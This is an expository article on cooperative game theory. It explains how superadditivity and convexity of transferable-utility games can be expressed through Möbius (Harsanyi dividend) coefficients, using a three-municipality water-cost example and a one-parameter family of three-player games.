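# Superadditive and convex cooperative games, described by their unanimity-game (Möbius) coefficients

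## Games in which coalitions have a worth

Cooperative game theory is the study of situations in which people, firms or governments can make binding agreements. Theorists want to know how much each group could achieve by itself, and how the members might divide what they achieve together. They leave out the moves and strategies studied in noncooperative game theory. Serrano (2007) explains in *Cooperative Games* that they start from the groups and the payoffs available to each, hoping to reach conclusions that do not depend on the details of the bargaining.

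In the simplest version, a game is a list of numbers, one for each group of players. We can also write this list as a weighted sum of unanimity games. In each unanimity game, a group earns 1 if it contains a certain set of players and 0 if it does not. The weights carry the same information as the original numbers, but some properties are easier to see in one list than in the other. The two properties that matter most are superadditivity (separate groups never lose by merging) and convexity (a player adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one inside it). The question is what each property requires of the weights.

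### Players, coalitions and worth

Let N be a finite set of n players. A coalition is any subset of N, and N itself is called the grand coalition. A game is a function v that gives each coalition S a real number v(S), called the worth of S, with v(∅) = 0. We write v(i) for v({i}) and v(ij) for v({i, j}).

Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1980), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, use a small invented case to prepare for a real water project in Sweden. Three neighbouring municipalities, A, B and C, need a water supply. Each can build its own plant, or several can share one. The costs, in millions of dollars a year, are these:

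| Coalition | Cost of separate plants | Cheapest way to serve the coalition | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 |
| B | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| A, B | 10.7 | 10.3 | 0.4 |
| A, C | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| B, C | 5.7 | 5.3 | 0.4 |
| A, B, C | 12.2 | 10.6 | 1.6 |

A and C save nothing as a pair because B lies between them. The last column is a game. If c(S) is the cheapest cost of serving S, the worth of S is what its members save by acting together:

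v(S) = Σ c(i) − c(S), with the sum over the players i in S.

A subgame restricts the function v to the coalitions inside some smaller set R of players. In the subgame on A and B, for instance, each player alone has worth 0 and the pair has worth 0.4. Superadditivity and convexity are conditions on all pairs of coalitions, so every subgame of a superadditive game is superadditive, and every subgame of a convex game is convex.

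### What transferable utility assumes

A single number can describe a coalition's worth only if its members can divide that amount however they like. The full name for such a game is therefore a cooperative game with transferable utility. For example, A can take all of the 1.6 million, or B and C can share it, without changing the total.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), ensured this by assuming that every participant wants money, that money is "unrestrictedly divisible and substitutable, freely transferable", and that it is identical to whatever satisfaction the participant seeks. Kalai (2007), in *Games in Coalitional Form*, gives a weaker condition that is also sufficient. Each player's utility is the utility of whatever else happens to them plus the money they hold, and everyone has enough money to make the payments. An extra dollar is then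 worth the same to every player, rich or poor. Shapley and Shubik (1968), in *On Market Games*, describe an ideal money without income effects or transfer costs. This is a strong assumption about people but a fairly mild one about municipal accounts.

The words "by itself" also imply that v(S) must not depend on what the players outside S do. The water example meets this condition, since Young and colleagues define c(S) as the least cost of serving S independently of how anyone else gets their water. Other cases are harder. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, reads v(S) as the amount S can be sure of winning whatever the others do, and warns that this number can be too pessimistic. If the outsiders could hurt S only by hurting themselves, v(S) reflects a threat they might never carry out. In some models, a coalition's worth depends on how the remaining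 players group themselves, but in 2007 Kalai judged the literature on such models not highly developed.

### Additive games and the gains from cooperation

A game is additive if every coalition's worth is the sum of its members' own worths:

v(S) = Σ v(i), with the sum over i in S, for every coalition S.

Players gain nothing by cooperating in such a game, and n numbers determine it completely. If the water costs had this form, each municipality would pay for its own plant, and Young and colleagues call the cost-sharing problem trivial in that case.

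Additive games earn their place when one adds them to other games. Let b be an additive game in which player i is worth bᵢ, write b(S) for the sum of bᵢ over S, and let w(S) = v(S) + b(S). One can think of bᵢ as a private income that player i has in any case and brings along to every coalition. The gain from cooperation in S is its worth minus what the members would have alone, and for w this comes to

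w(S) − Σ w(i) = v(S) + b(S) − Σ v(i) − Σ bᵢ = v(S) − Σ v(i).

The private incomes cancel from v(S∪T) − v(S) − v(T) when S and T are disjoint, and from v(S∪T) + v(S∩T) − v(S) − v(T) for any S and T, because each player appears in S∪T and S∩T together exactly as often as in S and T together. A game is superadditive if the first expression is never negative for disjoint S and T, and convex if the second is never negative for any S and T. Adding an additive game therefore changes neither property.

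Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, calls two games strategically equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus an additive game. The multiple is a change of currency and the additive part a change in private incomes. The most convenient game to pick from each such family is usually the zero-normalization of v,

v₀(S) = v(S) − Σ v(i), with the sum over i in S,

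in which every single player is worth 0 and only the gains from cooperation remain.

The municipalities discussed earlier are an example if we treat a cost as a negative worth, so that a coalition S is worth −c(S). The single players are then worth −6.5, −4.2 and −1.5, and the zero-normalization of this game is the column of savings in the table.

Monotonicity does depend on the additive part, as the same pair of games shows. A game is monotone if a coalition never loses worth by taking in more players, that is, v(S) ≤ v(T) whenever S ⊆ T. The savings game is monotone. The game of negative costs is not, since A alone is worth −6.5 while A and B together are worth −10.3. Yet the gains from cooperation are the same in both games, so monotonicity alone is a poor guide to whether cooperation is beneficial.

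### Divisions, objections and the core

Suppose all the players work together and have v(N) to divide. A division is a list x of payoffs, one xᵢ for each player i, that adds up to v(N). We write x(S) for the total payoff to the members of S.

A coalition S has an objection to x if x(S) < v(S). Its members could walk out, earn v(S) by themselves, pay each of their number what x would have paid, and still have v(S) − x(S) left over to share. With an equal split of the remainder, everyone in S is better off than under x. (Here transferable utility does real work: without it the coalition might have more in total and still be unable to make each member better off.) The core is the set of divisions to which no coalition has an objection:

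core(v) = { x : x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every S ⊆ N }.

Suppose the municipalities propose to split the bill of 10.6 million into 6.3 for A, 4.1 for B and 0.2 for C. Nobody pays more than they would alone, so no single municipality has reason to object. But A and B together would pay 10.4 million, and they could build a plant for the two of them for 10.3 million. The proposal saves them 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 million, which is less than v(AB) = 0.4 million, so it lies outside the core. An equal division of the savings, about 0.53 million each, meets every condition and lies in the core.

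Rules of thumb can fail sooner than that. Young and colleagues found that dividing the cost in proportion to population would charge A more than the 6.5 million its own plant would cost, and dividing it by water use would charge A even more. They also point out that the core can be described by minimum payments instead of maximum ones. Since the shares must add up to 10.6 million, saying that A and B together pay at most 10.3 million is the same as saying that C pays at least 0.3 million, which is the extra cost of including C. A division is therefore in the core if no group pays more than its own alternative would cost, or equivalently, if every group pays at least what it adds to the total cost.

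Adding private incomes shifts the core without changing its shape. If x is in the core of v, then giving each player i the amount xᵢ + bᵢ is in the core of v + b, because both sides of every core inequality rise by b(S). Subtracting b proves the converse. Dehez calls this property covariance and lists it among the basic properties that any rule for dividing v(N) should have.

The definition of the core is limited by the assumption that any group can form and leave. The core may also be empty, or it may contain many divisions with no rule in the definition for choosing among them.

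### A family of three-player games

For comparing properties it helps to have one example with a dial on it. Take three players and set

v(i) = 0 for each single player, v(ij) = a for each pair, and v(N) = 1,

where a is any real number. One can picture three firms that save 1 by sharing a facility among all three, while any two of them save a. A negative a describes pairs that get in each other's way.

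Two values of a give familiar games. With a = 0 the firms save something only if all three take part, which is the unanimity game on N. With a = 1 any two players can achieve as much as all three. Kalai gives a parliamentary version, in which a law needs 50 votes and the parties hold 12, 38 and 49. Any two parties can pass a law and no party can pass one alone, so the three are in identical positions despite their different sizes. The core of this game is empty. In any division of the total worth of 1, some party receives a positive amount, so the other two share less than 1 and have an objection.

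The family is less special than it looks. Let all three players be interchangeable, with worths p for one player, q for a pair and r for the whole group, and suppose that r is greater than 3p, so that full cooperation yields a gain. Zero-normalize the game and divide by r − 3p. The result is the game in the family with

a = (q − 2p) / (r − 3p).

If we ignore private incomes and the choice of currency, a single number a describes each such game. Superadditivity, convexity, a non-empty core and the other properties each hold for a different range of a, so comparing the ranges shows how much stronger one property is than another.

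### Cones of games

A game on n players assigns a number to each non-empty coalition, so we can treat it as a point in a space of 2ⁿ − 1 dimensions. Three players need 7 dimensions and ten players need 1,023. Adding two games means adding their worths coalition by coalition, as if the same players shared a water plant and, separately, a road.

A set of games is a convex cone if, whenever it contains v and w, it also contains v + w and λv for every λ ≥ 0. The monotone games form a convex cone. If v(S) ≤ v(T) and w(S) ≤ w(T), adding the two inequalities gives the one required for v + w. The same argument works for any property that consists of linear inequalities with zero on one side. Dehez notes that the superadditive and the convex games form cones as well, as do the games whose weights are all non-negative. The games with a non-empty core also form a cone, because if x is in the core of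 v and y is in the core of w, then x + y is in the core of v + w.

Some natural classes of games are not cones. Games whose worths are all 0 or 1, such as voting games, do not form a cone because the sum of two of them can have a worth of 2. *Remarkable polyhedra related to set functions, games and capacities* (Grabisch, 2016) describes the monotone games with v(N) = 1, which form a bounded polyhedron. This class is not a cone either, because doubling one of its games gives v(N) = 2.

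Cones are useful here for two reasons. First, if a property defines a convex cone and holds for two values of a in the three-player family, it holds for every value in between, because a weighted average of two games in the family is the game in the family with the averaged a. Each such property therefore holds on an interval of values, and one needs to find only its ends. Second, each weight on a unanimity game is a sum of worths with plus and minus signs, so a linear inequality in the worths becomes a linear inequality in the weights. A property that defines a cone in terms of the worths therefore also defines one in terms of the weights, and vice versa, though the inequalities may look very different.

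### Where the ideas came from

Forgó (2004), in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*, credits von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book with the worth-function model that theorists have mostly used since. Lloyd Shapley used this model in *A value for n-person games* (1953), where he derived a single payoff for each player, the Shapley value, from three axioms. Dehez credits Shapley's work of that year with the proof that every game is a unique weighted sum of unanimity games. In 1959 John Harsanyi interpreted the weights as dividends that a coalition pays to its members, and he returned to the subject in *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game* (1963). Shapley's study of convex games appeared in 1971, but he had already set out its main results on the core in a RAND memorandum, *Notes on N-Person Games VII* (1965). Serrano traces the core to the economist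 Francis Edgeworth, who wrote of "final settlements" in 1881, and credits Donald Gillies with bringing it into game theory in the 1950s. Kalai cites Shapley as well as Gillies. The idea also arose independently in engineering. Young and colleagues report that Ransmeier, writing in 1942 about the Tennessee Valley Authority's dams, stated the rule that no group of users should pay more than its own alternative would cost.

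## Unanimity games and Möbius inversion

For a non-empty coalition T, the unanimity game u_T is the game with

u_T(S) = 1 if S contains every member of T, and u_T(S) = 0 otherwise.

The unanimity game on a coalition T is like a project that earns 1 if all the members of T take part, whoever else joins, and nothing otherwise. There are 2ⁿ − 1 such games, one for each non-empty coalition. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, calls them primitive games, because every game is a sum of multiples of them.

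If m(T) is the weight of u_T in this sum, then a coalition S earns the weight of every project whose whole team belongs to S:

v(S) = Σ m(T), with the sum over all non-empty T ⊆ S.

### Why the weights exist and are unique

For a known game v, the line above is a system of linear equations. It has one equation for each non-empty coalition S and one unknown, m(T), for each non-empty coalition T. List the coalitions by size, in any order within each size, and use the same list for the equations and the unknowns. With three players the system has this matrix:

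| S | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | u₁₂ | u₁₃ | u₂₃ | u₁₂₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 23 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 123 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For any number of players, the entry in row S and column T is u_T(S), which is 1 if T ⊆ S and 0 otherwise. To the right of the diagonal, T differs from S and is at least as large, so T is not a subset of S and the entry is 0. On the diagonal, T = S and the entry is 1. We can therefore solve the system from the top down, because each equation introduces one new unknown, with a factor of 1, and the earlier equations determine the others. The system has exactly one solution for any choice of worths, so the unanimity games form a basis of the space of games, which has dimension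 2ⁿ − 1.

Wiese (2010), in *Applied cooperative game theory*, also describes the basis of unit games, each of which is worth 1 for a single coalition and 0 for all others. The weights in that basis are the worths themselves, so changing to it gives no new information about v.

The equations are linear, so the coefficients depend linearly on the game. The coefficients of v + w are the coefficients of v plus those of w, and doubling a game doubles its coefficients.

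### Harsanyi's recursion

Solving from the top down amounts to the rule

m(T) = v(T) − Σ m(S), with the sum over the non-empty coalitions S that lie inside T and differ from T.

For one, two and three players it gives

m(i) = v(i),

m(ij) = v(ij) − v(i) − v(j),

m(ijk) = v(ijk) − v(ij) − v(ik) − v(jk) + v(i) + v(j) + v(k).

Harsanyi interpreted the coefficients as dividends. Each single player first receives their own worth. Each pair then pays out what it earns beyond its members' individual worths, each group of three pays out what it earns beyond the payments of its pairs and single players, and so on. A dividend can be negative, in which case the members pay in. Dehez points out that every coalition S can afford these payments, since the dividends of S and its subcoalitions add up to v(S). The recursion does not specify how a coalition divides its dividend among its members, but equal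 division gives the Shapley value.

In the water example, a single municipality saves nothing, so its coefficient is 0 and the coefficient of a pair equals the pair's saving, which is 0.4 million each for AB and BC and 0 for AC. The coefficient of the whole group is 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.8 million. Half of the total saving therefore comes from pairs, and the other half requires all three municipalities.

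### The inversion formula

The signs in the expression for three players alternate with the size of the coalition. The same pattern holds in general:

m(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|S|) v(S), with the sum over all S ⊆ T.

To prove it, replace each v(S) on the right by the sum of m(R) over R ⊆ S, and collect the terms that contain the same m(R). Its total factor is the sum of (−1)^(|T|−|S|) over all coalitions S with R ⊆ S ⊆ T. Let d be the number of players in T who are not in R. Each S in this range comes from T by removing k of these d players, which can happen in C(d, k) ways, where C(d, k) is the binomial coefficient. The factor of m(R) is therefore

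C(d, 0) − C(d, 1) + C(d, 2) − … ± C(d, d) = (1 − 1)^d.

If d is at least 1, the factor is zero; for example, d = 3 gives 1 − 3 + 3 − 1 = 0. If d = 0, then R = T and the factor is 1. Everything on the right therefore cancels except m(T).

The formula for m(T) uses only the worths of T and its subsets. A subgame therefore has the same coefficients as the full game on the coalitions they share, and adding a player does not change the coefficients of existing coalitions. The formula also gives whole-number coefficients when all the worths are whole numbers.

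### Rota's general setting

The proof used nothing about coalitions except which of them lie inside which others. Rota (1964), in *On the Foundations of Combinatorial Theory I. Theory of Möbius Functions*, treats the same problem for partially ordered sets. These are collections with an order relation ≤ under which two elements may be incomparable, as the coalitions {1, 2} and {2, 3} are under inclusion. Suppose that only finitely many elements lie between any two, and that g adds up the values of an unknown function f, starting from some lowest element:

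g(x) = Σ f(y), with the sum over all y ≤ x.

Then one can recover f from g by

f(x) = Σ g(y) μ(y, x), with the sum over all y ≤ x.

Here μ is the Möbius function of the ordered set. It satisfies μ(x, x) = 1 and, for x < y, μ(x, y) = −∑ μ(x, z), where the sum is over all z with x ≤ z < y.

For the whole numbers in their usual order, μ(n−1, n) = −1 and μ is 0 for larger gaps, so the formula reduces to f(n) = g(n) − g(n−1). Here g is the running total of f, and subtracting neighbouring totals recovers the individual entries. Rota calls this the discrete analogue of the fundamental theorem of calculus. For the positive integers ordered by divisibility, the formula becomes the one from number theory that August Möbius published in 1832, which gave the method its name.

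A coalition can be written as a list of n yes-or-no answers, one for each player's membership. For a single player, "no" comes before "yes", and μ(no, yes) = −1. Rota shows that the Möbius function of a product of orders is the product of their Möbius functions. Each player who is in T but not in S therefore contributes a factor of −1, which explains the sign (−1)^(|T|−|S|). Rota credits the general formula to Louis Weisner, to Philip Hall, who found it independently soon afterwards, and to Morgan Ward, who stated it in full generality.

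Game theorists need the wider setting when players can do more than join or stay out. Grabisch applies it to multichoice games, in which each player picks a participation level from 0 to k. The coefficient of a list of levels depends only on the game's values at that list and at the lists obtained by lowering some players by one level each.

### The three-player family and negative coefficients

In the family with v(i) = 0, v(ij) = a and v(N) = 1, the recursion gives

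m(i) = 0, m(ij) = a, m(N) = 1 − 3a.

The table shows these coefficients for several values of a, together with the amount 1 − a that the third firm adds when it joins the other two.

| a | m(ij), for each pair | m(N) | Added by the third firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −5 | −1 |

The coefficient of N is negative when a exceeds 1/3, even though the third firm can still add value. At a = 1/2, for example, it adds 1/2 to what the other two earn. The coefficient is negative there because the surpluses of the three pairs, 1/2 each, add up to 3/2, while the whole group produces only 1. More generally, Dehez shows that for three players with zero worth on their own, m(N) is negative exactly when the worths of the three pairs add up to more than v(N).

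This can easily happen because the pairs overlap. At a = 1, any two firms can do a job that saves 1. The coefficients of the pairs count this job three times, but the firms can do it only once, so the coefficient of N must be −2. The general rule for correcting this kind of overcounting is called inclusion-exclusion.

A group's coefficient is its worth minus the sum of its proper subgroups' coefficients. It can be negative when the last member to join adds a lot of worth, as at a = 1/2, or when that member lowers the group's worth, as at a = 2. A large positive coefficient can also be misleading. At a = −1, most of the value m(N) = 4 offsets the losses of the three pairs.

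### Differences as sums of coefficients

Most properties of games concern what happens when players join a coalition that already exists. For disjoint coalitions A and S, define the difference

Δ_A v(S) = Σ (−1)^(|A|−|K|) v(S∪K), with the sum over all K ⊆ A.

When A contains only player i, this is i's marginal contribution v(S∪{i}) − v(S). When A = {i, j}, it is

v(S∪{i, j}) − v(S∪{i}) − v(S∪{j}) + v(S),

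which is the change in i's marginal contribution when j joins. Adding another player i to A repeats the operation, because

Δ_(A∪{i}) v(S) = Δ_A v(S∪{i}) − Δ_A v(S).

Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, interpret Δ_A v(S) as the marginal interaction among the members of A in the presence of S. The coefficients give it directly:

Δ_A v(S) = Σ m(L), with the sum over all L such that A ⊆ L ⊆ A∪S.

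In terms of projects, one adds up those that need every member of A and nobody outside A∪S.

Both sides are linear in v, so it is enough to prove the identity for a single unanimity game u_L. The term u_L(S∪K) is 1 when L ⊆ S∪K and 0 otherwise. If L has a member outside A∪S, every term is 0, and so is the difference. Otherwise the term is 1 exactly when K contains A ∩ L, and each of the d members of A outside L may be in K or not. The signs then add up to (1 − 1)^d, as in the inversion formula. This is 0 unless d = 0, that is, unless A ⊆ L, in which case only K = A remains and contributes 1. So Δ_A u_L(S) is 1 when A ⊆ L ⊆ A∪S and 0 otherwise. Summing these values over all L, weighted by the coefficients of v, gives the identity.

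With S empty, the only possible L is A itself, so m(A) = Δ_A v(∅). A coefficient is thus a difference taken from the empty coalition. With A = {i}, the identity becomes

v(S∪{i}) − v(S) = Σ m(R∪{i}), with the sum over all R ⊆ S, including the empty set.

Tanino (2006), in *On Dividends for Cooperative Games*, uses this formula to translate conditions on marginal contributions into conditions on coefficients.

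To check this in the three-player family, let A = {1, 2}. If firm 3 is absent, the difference is m(12) = a. If firm 3 is present, the worths give 1 − a − a + 0 = 1 − 2a, and the coefficients give the same value, m(12) + m(N) = a + (1 − 3a). At a = 1/2, firm 2's arrival raises firm 1's contribution by 1/2 if firm 3 is absent but leaves it unchanged if firm 3 is present, because m(N) = −1/2 cancels m(12) = 1/2.

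### Private incomes, null players and necessary players

Suppose each player i receives a private income bᵢ. The additive game b is the sum of the games bᵢu_{i}, and because the coefficients are unique, b has coefficient bᵢ for each single player i and 0 for every larger coalition. Adding b to v therefore changes m(i) to m(i) + bᵢ and leaves the coefficients of larger coalitions unchanged. Zero-normalizing a game sets the coefficients of the single players to 0. Superadditivity and convexity do not depend on private incomes, so any condition for them in terms of the coefficients can involve only coalitions of two or more players.

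A null player adds nothing to any coalition, so that v(S∪{i}) = v(S) for every S. Such a player lies in no coalition with a non-zero coefficient. To see this, take a coalition T that contains i and, in the inversion formula, pair each S that lacks i with S∪{i}. The two have opposite signs, so

m(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|S|−1) [v(S∪{i}) − v(S)], with the sum over all S ⊆ T that lack i.

If i is a null player, every bracket is zero, so every coalition containing i has coefficient 0. Conversely, if all these coefficients are 0, then by the formula for marginal contributions, i adds nothing to any coalition.

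Marichal, Kojadinovic and Fujimoto, in *Axiomatic characterizations of generalized values*, call player i a dummy if i adds exactly v(i) to every coalition it joins. Apart from this fixed contribution, a dummy is a null player, so the only coalition containing i that can have a non-zero coefficient is {i}.

Dehez discusses a weaker kind of dependence, in which player i is necessary for player j, meaning that j adds nothing to any coalition without i. Then m(T) = 0 for every T that contains j but not i. The proof uses the same pairing, with j as the player who joins. No coalition inside T contains i, so j adds nothing in any pair. In the water example, B is necessary for both A and C, because neither of them saves anything, alone or with the other, unless B takes part. The coefficients of A, C and the pair AC are therefore 0, without any arithmetic.

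### Games as polynomials

We can describe a coalition S by n variables, with xᵢ = 1 if player i belongs to S and xᵢ = 0 if not. The product of the xᵢ over the members of T equals 1 exactly when all of them are in S, so it is the unanimity game u_T. Every game is therefore a polynomial whose coefficients are the m(T):

v(S) = Σ m(T) · (product of xᵢ over i in T), with the sum over all non-empty T ⊆ N.

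Grabisch and colleagues credit Peter Hammer and Sergiu Rudeanu with the theorem that any real function of 0-1 variables can be written in exactly one way as a polynomial in which no variable has a power above 1.

One can also reach the polynomial without knowing the coefficients beforehand. With two players, begin with a term for each coalition that vanishes unless exactly that coalition forms:

v(1)x₁(1 − x₂) + v(2)(1 − x₁)x₂ + v(12)x₁x₂.

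Multiplying out gives v(1)x₁ + v(2)x₂ + [v(12) − v(1) − v(2)]x₁x₂, where the bracket is m(12). With more players, the minus signs in the factors 1 − xᵢ produce the alternating signs of the inversion formula. The degree of the polynomial is the size of the largest coalition with a non-zero coefficient. A game of degree k is called k-additive, and it takes fewer numbers to describe when k is small.

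For the three-player family the polynomial is

a(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + (1 − 3a)x₁x₂x₃.

Differentiating the polynomial with respect to x₁ and then x₂ leaves a + (1 − 3a)x₃. This equals a when firm 3 is absent and 1 − 2a when it is present, the same two differences as before. They match because a polynomial that is linear in each variable changes by exactly its partial derivative with respect to one variable when that variable goes from 0 to 1. Grabisch and colleagues derive the difference identity this way.

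Guillermo Owen introduced the polynomial to game theory in 1972, letting its variables take any value between 0 and 1. If each player i joins independently with probability xᵢ, the polynomial gives the expected worth of the resulting coalition. For example, if each player in the majority game (the family's a = 1 case) joins with probability 1/2, the expected worth is 3 · 1/4 − 2 · 1/8 = 1/2, which is also the probability that at least two of the three join.

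Polynomials are also convenient when a player is a group with a game of its own, such as a member of parliament elected by a constituency. In *The Algebraic Structures of Social Organizations*, Laplace Mermoud and Roca i Lucio (2026) define the game that results when such a group replaces player i. If the group as a whole is worth 1 in its own game, this amounts to substituting the group's polynomial for xᵢ in the original game's polynomial. For example, replacing player 3 with voters 4 and 5, who must agree, turns x₁x₂x₃ into x₁x₂x₄x₅. They also prove that every game is a weighted sum of games built from two-player unanimity games by repeated replacements of this kind.

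### Symmetric games

In a symmetric game, the worth of a coalition depends only on its size, so that v(S) = f(|S|) for some function f with f(0) = 0. A coalition of t players contains C(t, k) coalitions of size k, and the inversion formula becomes

m(T) = Σ (−1)^(t−k) C(t, k) f(k), with t = |T| and the sum over k from 0 to t.

This expression is the t-th finite difference of f at 0. Subtracting each number in the sequence f(0), f(1), f(2), ... from the next gives a new row, and after repeating this on each new row for a total of t rounds, the first number in the last row is m(T). Coalitions of the same size therefore have the same coefficient. Conversely, as Tanino notes, if the coefficients depend only on size, then so do the worths. A symmetric game with n players thus requires finding only n coefficients, one for each size.

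For f(s) = s² the rows are as follows.

| | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(s) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| First difference | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | |
| Second difference | 2 | 2 | 2 | | |
| Third difference | 0 | 0 | | | |

Single players have coefficient 1, pairs have coefficient 2, and all larger coalitions have coefficient 0. A coalition of s players contains s single players and s(s − 1)/2 pairs, so its worth is s + 2 · s(s − 1)/2 = s². Each additional player increases the worth by more than the previous one did, even though every gain comes from a single player or a pair.

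For f(s) = 2^s − 1 the values are 0, 1, 3, 7, 15. The first differences are 1, 2, 4, 8, and the second differences are 1, 2, 4. Each later row also begins with 1, so every coefficient equals 1 and the game is the sum of all the unanimity games. This also follows directly, because a group of s players has 2^s − 1 non-empty subsets and each contributes 1.

In a symmetric game, Δ_A v(S) is the difference of order |A| of f at s = |S|, so the full difference table of f contains every Δ_A v(S). For the three-player family, f takes the values 0, 0, a, 1. The first differences are 0, a and 1 − a, the second differences are a and 1 − 2a, and the third is 1 − 3a.

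Voting games show how large the coefficients can become. Suppose a committee passes a motion when at least q members vote for it, so that f(s) is 0 below q and 1 from q onwards. The first difference of f is then 1 at s = q − 1 and 0 everywhere else. Taking another t − 1 differences gives a coalition of t ≥ q members the coefficient

m(T) = (−1)^(t−q) C(t − 1, q − 1).

In a five-member committee where three votes are needed, the coefficient is 1 for each group of three, −3 for each group of four and 6 for the full committee. The coefficients add up to 10 for the ten groups of three and −15 for the five groups of four, so the last one must be 6 for the total to be 1. The full committee's coefficient is therefore positive even though the fourth and fifth votes add nothing.

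In a twelve-member committee, the coefficient of the full committee is 462 if a motion needs six votes and −462 if it needs seven. Grabisch reports a theorem, from joint work with Pedro Miranda, that these are the largest and smallest coefficients a coalition of twelve can have in any monotone game with v(N) = 1. These limits roughly double with each additional player, although every worth in such a game lies between 0 and 1.

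## Superadditive games

A game v is superadditive if

v(S∪T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for all disjoint coalitions S and T.

The superadditivity inequality applies each time two disjoint groups merge, so if the players in N are partitioned into disjoint groups, the groups' total worth is at most v(N). Every convex game is superadditive, because the convexity inequality reduces to the superadditivity inequality when S and T are disjoint.

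### Why merging should be harmless

The usual argument for assuming superadditivity is that a merged group can still do whatever its parts did before. Dehez assumes it throughout his paper for this reason, writing that getting together is "beneficial, or at least harmless".

For some models, superadditivity can be proved. *Cooperative Integer Programming Games* (Lee, Hildebrand and Büyüktahtakın, 2026) studies players who each have a budget, a list of indivisible projects to spend it on, and limits on how much of each project they can take. A coalition S pools its members' budgets, and its worth v(S) is the highest profit it can then earn. If S and T are disjoint, S∪T can carry out the best plans of both coalitions together. The combined budget covers the combined cost, and each player does the same as before, so every individual limit still holds. Together the two plans earn v(S) + v(T),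 so v(S∪T) is at least that much.

Superadditivity can also be defined for games without transferable utility, where there are no worths to add. The survey *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (2026) defines it as the requirement that any payoffs feasible for S, combined with any payoffs feasible for T, be feasible for S∪T.

### When merging costs something

Aumann and Dreze (1974), in *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures*, find superadditivity "intuitively rather compelling", but explain that a game arising in practice could lack it because acting together may be difficult, costly or illegal, or because the players may have personal reasons not to. If the law forbids coalitions above a certain size, for instance, Aumann and Dreze would set the worth of every such coalition to minus infinity. A large negative number also works if worths must be real.

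They also give an example without any prohibition. Two independent farmers merge their farms and share the proceeds. Each now keeps only part of what an extra hour of work brings in, so both may work less carefully, and their joint output can fall even though the merged farm divides its labour better.

In Lee and colleagues' model, superadditivity can fail, depending on a single parameter α. When two or more members of a coalition have access to the same project, the model caps their joint use of it at a fraction α of the sum of their individual limits. The proof above requires α = 1. Suppose two players can each afford one unit of the same project, each has a limit of one unit, and each unit earns 1. Separately they earn 2 in total, but if α = 1/2, together they can take only one unit and earn 1.

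### The superadditive cover

There is a reply to these examples. If merging the work is wasteful, the players can leave the work separate and merge only the accounts. The best a coalition S can do in this way is

v̂(S) = the largest value of v(S₁) + … + v(Sₚ) over all partitions of S into groups S₁, …, Sₚ.

Aumann and Dreze call v̂ the superadditive cover of v. It is superadditive because a best partition of S and a best partition of T together form a partition of S∪T. It is also the smallest superadditive game that is at least v on every coalition. If w is any such game, then w(S) ≥ w(S₁) + … + w(Sₚ) ≥ v(S₁) + … + v(Sₚ) for every partition S₁, …, Sₚ of S, so w(S) ≥ v̂(S).

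If the core of v is non-empty, v and its superadditive cover v̂ have the same core. Let x be in the core of v. For any partition of S, x gives each group at least its worth, so x(S) is at least the sum of those worths, and hence at least v̂(S). Taking S = N gives v(N) ≥ v̂(N), and v̂ is never below v, so the two are equal and x is in the core of v̂. Conversely, if v̂(N) = v(N), any division in the core of v̂ is also in the core of v, because v̂(S) ≥ v(S) for every S. If v̂(N) exceeds v(N), the core of v is empty. Aumann and Dreze prove a more general version, in which the players have already split into groups and each group divides its own worth.

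How well this reply works depends on why merging reduced the total worth. It works well for the capped project, where the two players can apply separately and pool the income. It fails for the farmers, because the cover has them share the proceeds, and sharing the proceeds is what weakened their effort. It also fails for firms whose merger is illegal if the law forbids them to pool their profits too. In such cases v itself is the better description, even though it is not superadditive.

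Computing the cover can also be hard because the number of partitions grows very quickly. The value v̂(N) is the worth of the best partition of N. Lee and colleagues look for such a partition, but also require that no group inside a formed coalition has an objection. On benchmark problems, their method certified optimal solutions for up to 16 players. With 30 players, it came within 1% of proven optimality after computing 766 of the roughly one billion coalition worths.

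### Crossing sums

Superadditivity has a simple form in the coefficients. The worth of S∪T is the sum of m(L) over all non-empty L ⊆ S∪T. Subtracting v(S) removes the coalitions inside S, and subtracting v(T) removes those inside T. No non-empty coalition lies inside both, because S and T are disjoint, so nothing is subtracted twice. What remains is

v(S∪T) − v(S) − v(T) = Σ m(L), with the sum over all L ⊆ S∪T that meet both S and T.

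The crossing sum of two disjoint non-empty coalitions S and T is the sum of the Möbius coefficients of all coalitions within S ∪ T that include members of both. If each coefficient is read as the value of a project that needs every member of its coalition, the crossing sum is the total value of the projects that become possible only when S and T merge. A game is superadditive exactly when every crossing sum is non-negative.

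In the water example, if A joins B and C, the crossing sum includes the coefficients of AB, AC and ABC, which are 0.4, 0 and 0.8. The sum is 1.2 million, the same as the gain calculated from the worths, 1.6 − 0 − 0.4. If S has s members and T has t, the sum has (2^s − 1)(2^t − 1) terms, one for each choice of a non-empty subset of S and a non-empty subset of T. Merging two pairs, for example, involves nine coefficients: four for pairs, four for triples and one for the whole group.

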